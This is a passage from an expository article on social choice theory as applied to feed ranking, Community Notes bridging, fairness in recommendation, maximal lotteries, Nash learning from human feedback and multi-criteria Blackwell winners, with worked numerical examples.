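Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, scoring each 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This reduced anger and partisanship, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The resulting feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant but also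 more one-sided. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this, at least within a pool of about twenty tweets, about half of them chosen by the engagement ranking.

More recent evidence suggests that replies are a large part of the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X in late 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in those posts, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking favoured when it selected among them. The values expressed in posts that people engaged with depended on the kind of engagement:

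| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue. A formula that gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, as Twitter's did in 2023, could therefore show them more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues present this as an explanation that still needs testing. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded, roughly 65 of 961 events, so the figures for replies are much less certain than the others.

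X has changed the weight on replies since then. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says that a "15x boost" for predicted replies to friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other, so the weight is multiplied by four, not fifteen. The change treats a reply to a friend as better evidence of what someone wants than a reply to a stranger, which seems reasonable.

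Users could also choose the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people, in which participants could build feeds that reflected their chosen values by setting a weight for each value. These feeds are still ranked by a weighted sum, so some balanced options can never come first, whatever the weights. According to Cunningham and colleagues, few people use ranking controls when platforms offer them.

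### Learning from other users

Recommender systems predict what someone will do through *collaborative filtering*, inferring one person's tastes from the behaviour of many. The usual method is *matrix factorisation*. In a music recommender, the scores form a table with a row for each user and a column for each song. With a million users and 100,000 songs, the table has 100 billion cells, nearly all of them unknown. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each song an embedding, and calculates a score by multiplying the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. If each embedding has 16 coordinates, the whole table can be calculated from 17.6 million numbers.

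For example, if a user's embedding is (2, −1), a song at (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a song at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. The system adjusts the coordinates until they fit the data, without anyone deciding in advance what they mean. As a result, people with similar histories end up with similar embeddings.

Clicks and purchases contain no direct record of dislike. A person who hasn't played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. If developers treat every unplayed song as a zero, a sufficiently flexible model will learn to predict zero for precisely the songs it ought to be ranking. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, which introduced Bayesian Personalized Ranking, train on pairs instead:

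1. Pick a user u, an item i that the user has chosen, and an item j that the user has not.
2. Assume that u prefers i to j. Assume nothing about two items that the user has chosen, or two that the user hasn't.
3. Calculate the probability of this preference from s(u, i) − s(u, j), the difference between the user's scores for the two items, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Adjust the embeddings slightly to raise that probability, with a small penalty for large values, and repeat with another random triple.

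Users who share an embedding also share one set of scores, which can't express a majority cycle among them. Suppose three such users rank songs A, B and C as in Condorcet's cycle, so that two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. To give each of these preferences a probability of two thirds, the preferred song's score must be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three songs the same score, so small accidents in the data determine their order.

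Rendle and colleagues first allow any function of the user and the two items, which could record all three majorities. The limitation arises when they make that function a difference between two scores, which rules out cycles. This is natural for one person with a consistent ranking, which they assume each user has, but much less natural for a group of people whom the system can't tell apart, such as new users with almost no history. Heymann's alternative to Bayesian Personalized Ranking keeps the pairwise majorities instead of reducing them to scores.

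### Agreement across a divide

Platforms sometimes need one answer for everybody, for example when deciding whether to attach a correction to a post. On X, volunteers in the *Community Notes* programme write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X selects notes by *bridging*, which means favouring items approved by people who usually disagree. Choosing the notes with the most favourable ratings might only show which political side had more raters.

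Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described the method in 2022. It uses matrix factorisation, but with a different purpose. Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The number μ is the general average, iᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. If the two are on the same side, their product raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's popularity that the other terms don't explain. X uses it to decide whether to show the note, and the main model generally requires a value of at least 0.40. The fitting process penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fᵤ and fₙ, so the model explains high ratings by shared opinion where possible.

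Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the line and 20 are at −1. All 80 at +1 find note Q helpful, and none of those at −1 do. In each group, 70 per cent find note P helpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the penalties and set μ and every iᵤ to zero.

| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Average of all ratings | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

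For Q, the two camps' ratings require iₙ + fₙ = 1 and iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ = fₙ = 1/2. The sizes of the camps don't affect this result, and P ranks first. A head-to-head majority vote would choose Q, because the 24 members of the larger camp who dislike P prefer Q, the 14 members of the smaller camp who like P prefer P, and everyone else rates the two notes equally. Bridging therefore departs from Condorcet's principle by design. This makes sense if people's ratings reflect loyalty as well as accuracy, but it also means that a true note can fail because it embarrasses one side.

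There is encouraging evidence that bridging is a sign of quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those with a uniform one. They also report Twitter researchers' finding that notes chosen by bridging were rated more helpful and did more to correct false information. They describe the line of opinion as the one that most divides people over a particular tweet, but the formula fits a single line to the ratings of all notes.

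As a result, the method can miss disagreements that don't follow the main line. Suppose the line runs from left to right, and all 80 young raters like a note about pensions while none of the 20 old raters do. Both age groups are evenly split between left and right. The note's average rating is then 0.8 on each political side, so iₙ is 0.8 and the note appears to have broad support. With a second factor for age, the same calculation as for Q would lower iₙ to 0.5. But each additional factor needs enough ratings from people on both sides of the new divide, which many notes don't receive.

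X's later code partly addresses this problem by fitting separate models to notes on certain topics, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the rivalry between the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. The line that divides football fans can therefore differ from the one that divides voters. Each topic's model still uses only one line, so the problem remains for topics that divide people in two independent ways.

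### Fairness concerns as voters

Recommender systems also affect people other than their users. On Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, a ranking based only on lenders' tastes may leave borrowers from some regions or industries with little chance of a loan. In 2022, Robin Burke, Nicholas Mattei and colleagues proposed SCRUF-D, a system that handles several such fairness concerns at once. It represents each concern by a software agent with its own fairness measure and way of scoring items, and makes two social choices every time a user arrives.

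The first decides which fairness agents take part, based on how far recent recommendations have fallen short on each concern and whether the user is likely to be receptive to it. Suppose the shortfall is 0.30 for region and 0.05 for industry, and the user's receptiveness is 0.2 for region and 0.8 for industry. If the system multiplies shortfall by receptiveness and draws one agent at random in proportion to the results, the region agent has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen (0.06 against 0.04). As recommendations for one region catch up, its agent takes part less often.

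The second choice combines the selected agents' preferences with those of the ordinary recommender. If the recommender scores three loans at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the region agent adds 0.2 to the second and third, the totals are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7. The second loan moves to the top, and the third stays last because this lender is unlikely to want it.

Burke and colleagues also tried voting rules such as Borda's and Copeland's at this stage. Pairwise majorities are of little use when the only voters are the recommender and one fairness agent. If their weights are equal, every disagreement is a tie, and if not, the heavier one decides every comparison. With two fairness agents there are three voters, and their rankings can form a Condorcet cycle. In the group's later experiments, different combinations of rules led to different but consistent trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Repetition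 makes these trade-offs easier to accept, because a concern that loses in one round gains influence in later ones. But someone still has to decide which concerns get an agent and what counts as a shortfall.

### A slate instead of a winner

Most recommender systems show several items at once, so they can apply a weaker version of Condorcet's principle. In 2011, Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine defined a *Condorcet winning set* as a set of options such that, for any option outside it, more than half the voters prefer some member of the set to that option, though not necessarily the same member. If the set has only one member, that member is the Condorcet winner.

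In the three-voter cycle, A and B form a winning set because the first voter prefers A to C and the second prefers B to C. The three-member committee setting budgets for parks and roads had no stable point. But a slate containing two members' ideal points cannot be beaten by a majority, because neither of those members would prefer an outside proposal.

A slate never needs more than five options, however many voters and options there are. Elkind and colleagues proved that its length need not grow faster than the logarithm of the number of options, which is about 13 for 10,000 songs. Moses Charikar and colleagues then proved in 2024 that six options are always enough, and Thanh Nguyen, Haoyu Song and Young-San Lin reduced this to five in 2025. Elkind and colleagues had already found an election that needs three, so the worst case is three, four or five.

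Two attributes don't require a longer slate. Alexandra Lassota, Adrian Vetta and Bernhard von Stengel proved that three options are enough if voters and options are points on a plane and the distance between them is the sum of their differences on the two attributes.

Longer slates can satisfy more than a bare majority. Charikar and colleagues showed that there is always a slate of k options for which less than a share α of voters prefer any given outsider to everything on it, provided that

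α / (1 − ln α) ≥ 2 / (k + 1)

X's code returns 35 posts for each request, and with 35 options α can be as low as 16 per cent. This guarantee applies to a single slate shown to everybody, before any personalisation.

The definition counts only each voter's favourite member of the slate, and it can still ignore a large minority. If 51 listeners want jazz and 49 want metal, a slate of only jazz is a Condorcet winning set, even if there is room for both. People must also be able to find the item they like. A video service can display five thumbnails and let the viewer pick, but when it plays the next video automatically, it has to choose one.

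## Can a lottery stand in for the missing majority winner?

A music service that plays one song at a time or a chatbot that gives one answer can't offer a slate. If every option loses to some other option, it can still draw one at random, with the probabilities set so that no other way of drawing does better in majority comparisons. Such a probability distribution is called a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered it since.

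### Majority margins and the game behind them

The *majority margin* of A over B is the share of people who prefer A to B minus the share who prefer B to A. If 60 per cent prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, A's margin over B is 0.2 and B's margin over A is −0.2. The *expected margin* of one lottery over another is the average margin of an option drawn from the first over an option drawn from the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero.

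Suppose ten people compare songs A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The tenth judges songs by several criteria and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle is not a problem for maximal lotteries, because they use only the pairwise totals.

| Comparison | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
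| C over A | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |

The lottery draws songs A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against A, it gains 0.4 when it draws C and loses 0.2 when it draws B, so its expected margin is 0.4c − 0.2b. Against B the expected margin is 0.2a − 0.6c, and against C it is 0.6b − 0.4a. All three margins are zero if b = 2c and a = 3c. Since the probabilities add up to one, a is 1/2, b is 1/3 and c is 1/6.

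| Opponent | Contribution of A (1/2) | Contribution of B (1/3) | Contribution of C (1/6) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.067 | +0.067 | 0 |
| B | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery also ties with any mixture of the three songs, because its result against a mixture is an average of these zeros. A lottery with equal odds would not work, since it loses to B by 0.13 on average.

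In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A comes up most often because C, the only song that beats it, loses heavily to B. With the same votes, Borda's rule always picks B, which scores 0.6, while A and C tie on 0.45.

A maximal lottery always exists, which can be shown with a game. Two players each secretly name a song, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's song over the second's. If the margin is negative, the first pays the second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player can randomise to guarantee at least a certain average gain, and the second can randomise to lose no more than that amount on average. This game is the same for both players, so that amount is zero. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that guarantees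 an average result of at least zero. Rock, paper, scissors is the special case in which all three margins are equal and each option has a probability of one third.

Linear programming can find the lottery, which is unique if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between two options. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability if there is one, and an option gets none if everyone prefers the same other option to it. For the committee voting on parks and roads, the lottery gives x, y and z a probability of one third each. Adding the proposal (−2, −7) doesn't change the lottery, because all three members prefer x to it. However, von Neumann's theorem covers only a finite list of options, so it doesn't directly apply to a committee that can propose any point on the plane.

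### An urn that approximates the lottery

Linear programming requires the margin for every pair. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, describe a procedure that needs neither the margins nor anyone's full ranking:

1. Fill an urn with balls, each labelled with an option, in any proportions.
2. Pick a voter at random, who draws two balls. The option this voter prefers is the group's decision for the round.
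3. Relabel the losing ball with the winning option and put both balls back.
4. Repeat, but once in a while relabel a randomly drawn ball with a randomly chosen option.

An option spreads through the urn when its expected margin against the current mix is positive. If the urn starts with equal numbers of A, B and C from the ten-person example, B spreads first because its expected margin is 0.13, while A and C each have −0.07. Once B is common, A spreads because it beats B, and then C spreads because it beats A. When the shares of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, every option has an expected margin of zero, so none tends to spread.

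The occasional random relabelling is essential because without it, an urn with a finite number of balls eventually loses every option but one. In an idealised urn with infinitely many balls, the mix can circle the maximal lottery for ever, so that only its average over time approaches the lottery.

Brandl and Brandt proved that if random relabelling is rare enough, and the urn is then made large enough, the mix is close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds. The proportion of rounds that each option wins is also close to its probability in the lottery. But the mix keeps fluctuating and sometimes drifts away, so it isn't guaranteed to be close in any particular round. If relabelling is too rare for the size of the urn, a single option fills the urn most of the time.

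In one simulation, 900 voters had a Condorcet winner and the urn held 50 balls. From round 177 to round 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had answered a question by round 177, and the result could have been the same with nine million voters. For a three-option cycle, the simulation used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds, far more questions than a small group would tolerate.

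The procedure suits a radio station better than a parliament. The urn adjusts without restarting when listeners or songs come and go. Heymann's algorithm for users who share an embedding is a neural version of the same process. Voters who care only about the current round have no reason to lie, but those who look further ahead may have one.

If the urn starts with equal numbers of each option and nobody ever relabels a ball, options win in proportion to their Borda scores. Borda's principle therefore differs from Condorcet's here in the opponents an option faces. Under Borda's rule the mix of opponents is fixed, whereas relabeling shifts it toward the options that have been winning.

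### Two conditions that only maximal lotteries meet

Majorities are one reason to use maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, give another, by proving that no other rule meets both of these conditions:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding variants of an option leaves the probabilities of all other options unchanged, and the variants divide the original probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

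For example, suppose the radio station adds a remix of B, and everyone ranks it directly next to the original. A and C keep their probabilities of 1/2 and 1/6. If most people prefer the original to the remix, the original also keeps its 1/3.

Borda's rule meets the condition about groups but not the one about variants, so a few paraphrases could change the winner in reward modelling. Some Condorcet-consistent rules meet the condition about variants but not the one about groups. Brandl and Brandt show that no rule can meet both without using probabilities, even if it allows ties.

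Brandl and colleagues proved an earlier version about shares of an electorate, and the 2026 version covers elections with a finite number of voters. It assumes that copying every voter changes nothing, that a very large group can outweigh a small one, and that one extra voter can always break a tie between lotteries. It also assumes that, with one voter and two options, the rule does not make the option the voter likes less its only choice. It is not known whether the first assumption is necessary, but the others are. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a finite supply, some other rules qualify, but they always choose approximately maximal lotteries.

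This is a strong argument for anyone who cares about both conditions, but a group that worries most about dishonest voting has good reason to prefer a random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite option of a randomly chosen voter. It is the only rule that never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. It fails composition-consistency only in how it divides probability among variants. When there is a Condorcet winner, though, nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery either.

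### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already draws its responses at random, so its output for any prompt is a lottery. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the model to make this lottery maximal. The method replaces scores for individual responses with a model of pairwise preferences, which predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to another.

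The probability that one language model beats another is the average of P(y beats y′) over prompts, responses y from the first model, and responses y′ from the second. Nash learning looks for the model whose lowest win probability against any other model is highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, for a single prompt, this model's distribution over responses is a maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random.

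Nobody can list all the responses and solve the game directly, so developers use self-play. They compare the language model's responses with one another and train the model to make those that tend to win more likely. As with the urn, the responses that each one must beat change as training goes on. As in RLHF, developers also penalise drift from the model's earlier behaviour, so the result is a compromise between that behaviour and the maximal lottery.

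*Jackpot!* compares RLHF with a self-play method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The prompt asks for a favourite colour, and each training set contains 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. The first row below is the five-person example in which Borda's rule ranks the majority's favourite second.

| Simulated preferences | Answer after RLHF | Answer after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three people rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
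| The same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| A three-colour cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The three colours have equal Borda scores, so the choice of green in the last row is an arbitrary result of training. The results confirm the theory in a simple test with one prompt and three one-word answers. *Jackpot!* acknowledges that real preferences are much harder to estimate and depend on context.

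A third option can change the lottery between the other two when it completes a cycle. If the radio station had only songs A and B, the lottery would always play A, but once C is available it plays B a third of the time. *Jackpot!* concludes from the first two rows that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, but green makes no difference in those rows because everyone prefers red to it.

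### How much benefit can be lost

A method can respect majorities and still leave people much worse off on average than they could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how large this loss can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assuming that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit from the model the method produces. The best possible distortion is 1, while a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average benefit that was possible.

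Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the difference in scores becomes η times the difference in that person's own benefits. η measures how closely choices follow benefits. If η is 0, people choose at random. If η is 10, they choose a response that is better by 0.5 about 99.3 per cent of the time and one that is better by 1 about 99.995 per cent of the time. A high η makes choices more reliable, but it makes strong and moderate preferences produce almost the same choices.

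For Nash learning, the distortion is

K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No method can guarantee anything better if each person makes only one comparison. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting, the distortion is at most K², which grows like η², and at least about η when η is large.

| η | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
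| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with η = 10 shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 4.8 per cent of people get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. Every comparison splits evenly, because a few very reliable votes for A balance many almost random votes against it. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average benefit is 0.048, five times that of any other. If there are many responses, a method that relies on comparisons can only pick at random and will nearly always miss A.

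Nash learning does as well as this example allows because a maximal lottery at least ties with every alternative, including the response with the highest average benefit. The Bradley-Terry curve lies between two straight lines, which turns the tie into a statement about benefits:

(η/4) × (lottery's average benefit) ≥ (about 1/2) × (best response's average benefit)

The best response is therefore at most about η/2 times as good. A Borda winner need not tie with the best response. We know only that it does at least as well against the sampled mix as the best response does, so the proof has to compare each of them with that mix, and the factor K enters twice.

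RLHF can do far worse if a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In a counterexample by Gölz and colleagues, most people like C best, and nearly all comparisons are between C and either A or B. The original model hardly ever produces C, and the penalty prevents it from learning to. A tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. B therefore gets a higher score than A, and the model learns to produce B, even though A has a much higher average benefit. This gap grows exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about η/2 compared with the best model that stays equally close to the original. The counterexample requires the responses people compare to be very different from those the model produces, and it is unknown how badly RLHF can do when these responses match.

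### Distortion with several attributes

Gölz and colleagues let people's benefits vary in any way from one response to the next. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead assumes that benefits depend on d attributes. Each option has a non-negative score on every attribute, and its scores add up to one. Each person's benefit from an option is a weighted sum of its scores, with weights that also add up to one. People report exact rankings, so η does not apply.

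If each person's benefits can take any non-negative values that add up to one, the best possible distortion grows with the square root of the number of options for a lottery, and with the square of that number for a rule that picks one option without randomness. With d attributes, the bounds depend on d instead of the number of options. The best lottery has a distortion of order √d, and the best guarantee for a rule without randomness lies between order d² and order d³.

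One of the lotteries in the paper, which is not a maximal lottery, has a distortion of at most 2√d, where d is the number of attributes. With 100 attributes the limit is 20, whether there are a thousand responses or a billion, and duplicates don't raise it. This is a large improvement for language models. Half the time, the lottery draws from a random slate chosen so that, on average, few people prefer any given option left off the slate to everything on it. The other half of the time, it draws from a mix of options that covers the attributes as evenly as possible.

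More attributes therefore weaken the guarantee. But in tests on film ratings and a survey about abortion, the distortion possible given the votes fell as the number of attributes rose. The researchers fitted a new set of attributes for each number they tried, which makes the fall hard to explain. Still, it suggests that these data are unlike the worst cases behind the theory.

### Random answers to serious questions

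Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together should not get a randomly chosen answer. In the ten-person example, the lottery picks C one time in six, although eight of the ten people prefer B to C. A cautious group could always pick B, which loses only one comparison, by 6 to 4.

Brandl and colleagues reply that a maximal lottery is random only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas a random dictatorship is random in almost every election. Even then, the lottery usually involves few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen. They accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in major political elections and recommend them for small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, where luck evens out over time. A group can also treat the probabilities as shares, so that a song with a probability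 of one half gets half the airtime.

A lottery is easier to defend for music than for chatbots. Liu and colleagues proved that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of serious competing responses grows, so a chatbot might have to randomise often. A person with an urgent medical question also asks it only once, so later draws can't make up for a bad one. Randomness does no harm if all the responses likely to be drawn are good. Developers could exclude dangerous answers first and draw from the rest, but then the most important decision would be made outside the vote.

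### Near-duplicates

Exact copies of a response don't affect the probabilities of the others, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are to the original. Suppose 50.1 per cent of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Developers then add a paraphrase of A. If 50.1 per cent prefer the paraphrase to A, and 50.1 per cent prefer B to the paraphrase, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins. The lottery now picks each a third of the time, so B's probability rises from 0 to 1/3. The result is the same with majorities of 50.001 per cent.

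The majorities have barely changed, because people were nearly evenly split between A and B all along. But the jump matters a great deal to someone who strongly dislikes B. The weighted reward model by Procaccia and colleagues avoids such jumps in its scores.

### Strong preferences and minorities

Maximal lotteries don't account for how strongly people feel. In the college assistant example, leaving out Pell Grants is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery always selects that option, even though it makes users worse off on average. When majority preferences form a cycle, the size of each margin affects the lottery's probabilities, but a margin measures only how many people are on each side.

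Nash learning is a partial answer because its distortion of about η/2 is the lowest any method can guarantee from the same data. Better data would help more. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of preference in a population and how common each one is. Developers could then maximise average benefit directly, or give extra weight to the people who are worst off. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

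When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always picks it, so some groups may never get a turn. If 51 listeners want jazz and 49 want metal, a maximal lottery plays jazz all the time, whereas a random dictatorship would play metal 49 per cent of the time. But a random dictatorship never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If three people have different favourites and the same second choice, that second choice beats each favourite by 2 to 1, so a maximal lottery always picks it.

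Developers can try to get more varied responses by changing the payoffs in the game that Nash learning solves. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly which payoffs still select the Condorcet winner, which allow the model to mix several responses, and which keep it within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside it. But even if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, no smooth payoff that developers can learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique solution that matches a chosen target, such as giving each answer in proportion to its support.

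## Can one lottery win on every criterion at once?

A maximal lottery at least ties with every alternative when people compare options overall. But people may find one answer more helpful and another safer, and an overall comparison doesn't record this. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) ask people to compare each pair of options once per criterion, then look for a lottery that does acceptably well on all the criteria.

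### Win rates and target sets

The answers give one table of win rates for each criterion. If 70 per cent of people find car A more comfortable than car B and 20 per cent find it faster, A's win rate against B is 0.7 on comfort and 0.2 on speed. An option's win rate against itself counts as one half. A lottery's win rate on a criterion is the average of the win rates of the options it might draw, weighted by their probabilities.

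A *target set* specifies which combinations of win rates are acceptable. With two criteria, for example, it could contain every combination in which both rates are at least 0.4. Another target set lowers the minimum to 0.3 but requires the two rates to add up to at least 0.9, so it includes 0.3 and 0.6 but excludes 0.4 and 0.4. Raising a win rate never makes an acceptable combination unacceptable. The aim is to find a lottery whose win rates against each rival fall in the target set.

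There is some evidence that comparing options on each criterion helps. *CriterAlign* (2026) used language models to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. Methods that scored each piece separately on each criterion were right about half the time. A method that compared the two directly on each criterion was right 61.8 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 60.4 per cent for a single overall judgement.

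### Two options and two criteria

Suppose everyone prefers a to b on criterion 1 and b to a on criterion 2. A lottery picks a with probability p and b otherwise.

| Rival | Win rate on criterion 1 | Win rate on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| b | 1/2 + p/2 | 1/2 − p/2 |

The lottery needs p = 1 to win at least half the time against a on criterion 1, and p = 0 to do so against b on criterion 2. The two shortfalls are (1 − p)/2 and p/2, which add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. The even lottery comes closest, with a shortfall of 1/4 on each criterion. As in the proof of List's theorem, people agree completely on each criterion, and the conflict is between the criteria.

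With one criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a player loses nothing by revealing a lottery first. The order matters with two criteria, because a player who sees the rival's lottery can copy it and tie on both, but a player who commits first can't prepare for both a and b.

### Success on average

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studies what a player can achieve by playing such a game repeatedly. A target set is *approachable* if the player can bring the average result as close to it as they like, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set (one with no dents or holes) is approachable exactly when the player has an acceptable reply to every lottery the opponent might use. Copying the opponent's lottery is such a reply here, so a target of one half on both criteria is approachable.

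The player can get there by playing a when behind on criterion 1 and b when behind on criterion 2. Each round then either leaves the gap unchanged or pushes it back towards zero. After T rounds, neither average is more than 1/(2T) below one half, so after 100 rounds both are at least 0.495. In general, the player finds the point of the target set nearest to the average so far and plays to push the average towards it. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives 1/√T as the general rate at which the distance to the target set shrinks.

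This doesn't produce a lottery that works in a single play. If the opponent always plays b, the rule may play a once and then b forever. A fixed lottery with those proportions would almost always pick b, and would lose to a on criterion 1 nearly every time. The strategy works because it keeps reacting to the opponent, whereas a developer who must choose one lottery needs it to hold up against every alternative.

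### The Blackwell winner

For each lottery, Bhatia and colleagues therefore find the rival against which its win rates fall furthest from the target set. They call the lottery for which this distance is smallest the *Blackwell winner*. In the two-option example, the even lottery is the Blackwell winner if distance means the largest shortfall on any criterion. With a single criterion and a target of one half, the Blackwell winner is a maximal lottery.

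If the target is a minimum for each criterion, linear programming can compute the winning lottery. It finds the smallest number t for which some lottery comes within t of every minimum against every option. Five options and five criteria require only 25 inequalities, because the worst rival is always a single option. Other convex target sets need more general methods, but the problem remains convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the lottery can't get stuck at a poor solution.

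Getting the data is harder. With d options and k criteria, bringing the worst-case distance within ε of the best possible takes roughly

d² × k / ε²

comparisons, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Bhatia and colleagues proved that for many target sets no method can do much better. For 10,000 songs, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 50 billion comparisons.

### A test with self-driving cars

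The researchers tried the method on five policies for a simulated self-driving car. Policy A drives slowly in the right-hand lane, and B drives as fast as possible on the left. C is cautious, D drives towards other cars and obstacles, and E prefers the centre lane and moves ahead of other cars when it can.

Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, watched the policies on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. For each of the ten pairs, they compared the two cars on five criteria (less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash) and chose which they would rather ride in. C won all its overall comparisons, with 57 to 75 per cent of the votes, so the maximal lottery always picks C. C also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried, but only 11 per cent of people thought it was quicker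 than B.

The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data:

- The first required a win rate of at least 0.4 for collision risk, 0.2 for quickness and 0.3 for each of the other criteria. The method returned R1, a mixture of all five policies.
- The second required 0.25 on every criterion, and a total of 0.9 for aggressiveness and collision risk. The method returned R2, which uses E 65 per cent of the time and C 31 per cent.

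The win rates explain R2's proportions. In a mixture of only C and E, the car would be too slow compared with B if C's share were more than a third, and too aggressive or risky compared with C itself if that share were less than about 29 per cent.

In a second round, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the original policies. R2 beat C with 66 per cent of the vote (27 to 14) and E with 51 per cent. R1 lost to both, with 71 per cent preferring C and 61 per cent preferring E.

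R2's win over C is encouraging but not conclusive. If people had no preference between them, a result at least this good would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and adjusting for the researchers having tried two lotteries roughly doubles that figure. R1's failure also shows a weakness in the method. According to the first-round data, policy E met the first target on its own, so R1 was only one of many lotteries tied for first place. The method gave no basis for choosing R1 over E, which people liked better.

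The results also contradict the assumption that a mixture's win rate on each criterion is the average of its parts' win rates. The table shows the win rates against C expected under this assumption alongside those from the second round.

| Criterion | R1, predicted | R1, actual | R2, predicted | R2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
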